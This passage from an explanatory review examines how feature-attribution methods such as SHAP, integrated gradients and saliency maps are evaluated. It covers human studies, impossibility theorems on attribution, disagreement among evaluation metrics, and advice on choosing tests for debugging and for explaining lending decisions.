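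But the matching maps may have been correct. The network was only 93.2 per cent accurate on its training data. If the paper counted the flipped labels as correct when measuring accuracy, and most of the errors were on those images, the network had failed to learn roughly two-thirds of the wrong labels.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they had planted. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) argues that a misleading clue is harder to identify when nobody knows what to look for. Most developers who use saliency maps to search for bugs are in that situation.

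### Can people tell what the model used?

Yeh and colleagues tested whether people could work out from an explanation what a model relied on. Each picture had an image of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One model relied on the image and the other on the caption. The researchers checked this by testing each model on each half separately. The caption model was 98 per cent accurate with the caption alone and 50 per cent with the image alone.

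Sixteen people each did eight tasks, one for each combination of the two models and four explanations, so each explanation was tested 32 times. The last column gives the number of correct answers, calculated from the reported accuracy.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 | 15 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 | 17 |
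| Explanation with the lowest infidelity | 0.00 | 0.88 | 28 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Yeh and colleagues say that infidelity generally agrees with human performance, but the first three explanations differ by only one answer each and none is distinguishable from guessing. The fourth is clearly better, since someone guessing would get at least 28 out of 32 right only about once in 100,000 tries. But Yeh and colleagues designed it to predict what happens when the left or right half of the picture disappears, which is almost exactly what participants had to work out. The study therefore shows that an explanation built for the question can help, but not that low infidelity helps in general.

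The study didn't test stability directly, but smoothing, which usually makes gradients more stable, produced only one more correct answer. Dependence on the model wasn't enough to make an explanation good either. In a separate check in the same paper, randomising the last layer of an image network substantially changed the first three methods' signed attributions, with rank correlations of 0.10 to 0.18.

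People may also ignore explanations. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 participants acted as testers for a company selling a model that identifies dog breeds. They saw pictures, predictions and saliency maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

| Explanation | Median for a normal model | Median for a model that relied on the background |
|---|---|---|
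| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants gave the faulty model lower ratings, though some still recommended it. With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same for both models. Participants firmly rejected models with other faults, such as a scrambled top layer, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely more on explanations in less familiar tasks, where they can't easily spot a wrong answer.

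### Different models can have the same attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that some attributions can't reliably answer questions about a model's behaviour near an input, however stable or model-dependent the attributions are. The main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

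The problem arises even in a model with one feature. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, completeness requires the attribution to be $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Model | Output from 0 to 0.8 | Output above 0.8 | Attribution at 1 | Effect of raising the input slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | $x$ | 1 | output rises |
| B | $1.5x$ | $2 - x$ | 1 | output falls |
| C | $2 - 1.5x$ | $x$ | −1 | output rises |

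A and B have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways. A and C have opposite attributions even though they behave identically near the input. These mismatches occur because the attribution also depends on how the model behaves at the baseline, which is far from the input.

Now suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to say whether raising the input raises the output. If they say yes with probability $q$ for model A, they must also say yes with probability $q$ for model B, where the answer is no. Their chances of being right are $q$ and $1-q$, which add up to 1, just as they would for a coin toss. The theorem generalises this to

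$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models that behave in one chosen way near the input. Sensitivity, here in a fourth meaning of the word, is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models that behave in another chosen way there.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood we are asking about, such as 0 in the example. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with a suitable piecewise-linear shape further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere.

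This worst-case result doesn't mean that SHAP is no better than guessing for a typical trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average case, with models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $n$ is at least 2 and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the attribution at $x = 1$ differs in sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time. Their stated conditions are too loose, because for $n = 2$ and a baseline fixed at 0.775, the signs differ only about 2 per cent of the time. The result holds if the baseline values also average zero, as they do when researchers centre their data. For $n = 2$, the signs then differ about 30 per cent of the time.

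They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each feature, they asked whether raising or lowering it would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually responsive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

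These questions concern changes of at most 10 per cent of a feature's range, which favours local methods. SHAP answers a different question because it compares the input with a baseline, but people do use it for questions like these. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who, in a study of clinical trials, took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results.

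Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model repeatedly instead. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and we want to detect any change of at least 0.01 in the output as the feature rises by up to 0.05. If there is such a change, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range, so eleven random queries would have a 91 per cent chance of finding a difference. The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features would require roughly 20,000.

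In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove another impossibility theorem, about retraining. If features are strongly related, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features without ties. For example, if a dataset records income in both dollars and euros, one training run may produce a model that uses only dollars and another a model that uses only euros. The ranking has to change between the two models to be faithful to each, so keeping it stable requires treating the features as tied. The computer-checked proof covers retraining rather than small changes to the input, so an explanation could pass every stability test in the earlier sections and still change when a lender retrains its model. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They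 recommend averaging over at least 25 models and accepting ties.

### Do the scores agree with each other?

Most models have no planted feature, so researchers rely on scores such as infidelity and max-sensitivity. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), such scores usually give only a rough idea of how methods compare, not of how good any of them is. The comparison can also depend on which score is used. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites the LATEC benchmark, which applied 20 measures to 17 explanation methods and found that conflicting measures made the rankings unreliable.

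*DocXEval* found strong correlations among five measures of faithfulness, but infidelity didn't correlate with any of them. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses each explanation to build a simple predictor and tests how well it reproduces the model's output on new data. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, the rankings of four explanation methods by this test and by infidelity had an average correlation of 0.43. Infidelity may therefore agree with other measures in some settings but not in others, which isn't surprising, since it depends on which changes to the input users choose to test.

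Agreement between scores can also mislead. Two tests that replace pixels with black could favour the same methods because they share a baseline. *DocXEval* notes that closely correlated measures may be redundant, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

In March 2026, Schiller and colleagues compared eight measures using explanations of a model's uncertainty instead of its predictions. They ran a network many times with parts of it randomly switched off, explained each prediction, and scored each feature by how much its attribution varied between runs. On a wine dataset with 11 features, SHAP did best on one measure of stability and worst on another. The ranges in the table cover two ways of switching off parts of the network.

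| Method | Relative input stability (lower is better) | Rank correlation between repeated explanations of the same input (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 24.1–45.9 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Integrated gradients | 25.9–35.3 | 0.97–0.98 |
| SHAP | 4.5–4.9 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 172.8–510.4 | 0.12–0.13 |

SHAP looked the most stable when the input changed slightly, but it ranked the features almost at random each time it explained the same input. This is probably because it gave all the features nearly the same score, so small random differences could reorder them completely without changing any score by much. The paper also measures how evenly the scores are spread, and SHAP got 2.38, where the maximum for 11 features is 2.40. Scores this even are close to a constant explanation, which gets a perfect stability score.

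Schiller and colleagues also tested whether relative input stability ranked the explanation methods in the same order from one wine to the next, and the average correlation was only 0.14. A few extreme values dominated the average relative input stability score, so they advise against using the mean. Two measures of whether explanations reflect known sources of uncertainty were almost uncorrelated. Schiller and colleagues think the two capture different aspects of the same property, but we would also see no correlation if one of them were mostly noise.

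They conclude that no single measure is enough. Sarpong and Commey agree, and recommend using several and reporting where the measures disagree. This is better than choosing one favourable score, but an average could still hide a serious failure, such as SmoothGrad's low fidelity in *Rethinking Robustness*.

### Choosing a test for the task

An explanation used for debugging has to depend on the model, so a randomisation test that scrambles the whole network is a sensible first step. Zhou and colleagues recommend following it with a "dry run", in which developers train a model that must use a known feature and check that the explanation highlights it. A developer who suspects that a model relies on hospital watermarks could plant similar watermarks, including faint ones. If the explanation of the real model then highlights a watermark, the developer can remove the watermark and see whether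 the prediction changes. Low input sensitivity is less important for debugging, since a sudden change in the explanation may reveal the bug.

Researchers comparing explanation methods need tests that can expose a bad method. To check a test, they can score a constant map, random noise and an edge detector alongside the real methods. If one of these controls does well, a high score on that test is weak evidence that an explanation is good. Tests with planted features, such as watermarks, are especially useful because researchers know what the model used, though a method that finds watermarks may miss other features.

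Someone affected by a decision usually wants to know why it happened or how to change it. If a lender tells an applicant that a higher income would have led to approval, the lender can check this by running the model with that income. Two nearly identical applicants who were both refused would reasonably expect similar reasons, so the lender could also compare explanations for such pairs and investigate large differences. Some of these differences may be correct, because the best advice can change even between similar applicants. Before presenting the reasons as facts about an applicant's finances, the lender should also check whether they stay the same when the model is retrained, as Caraker and colleagues suggest.

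None of these checks shows that the person affected by a decision will understand the explanation, and asking whether they found it convincing isn't enough. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, cites studies in which people tended to believe an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random. A better test would be to have people use the explanation to predict which change would reverse the decision, then check their predictions against the model's output.
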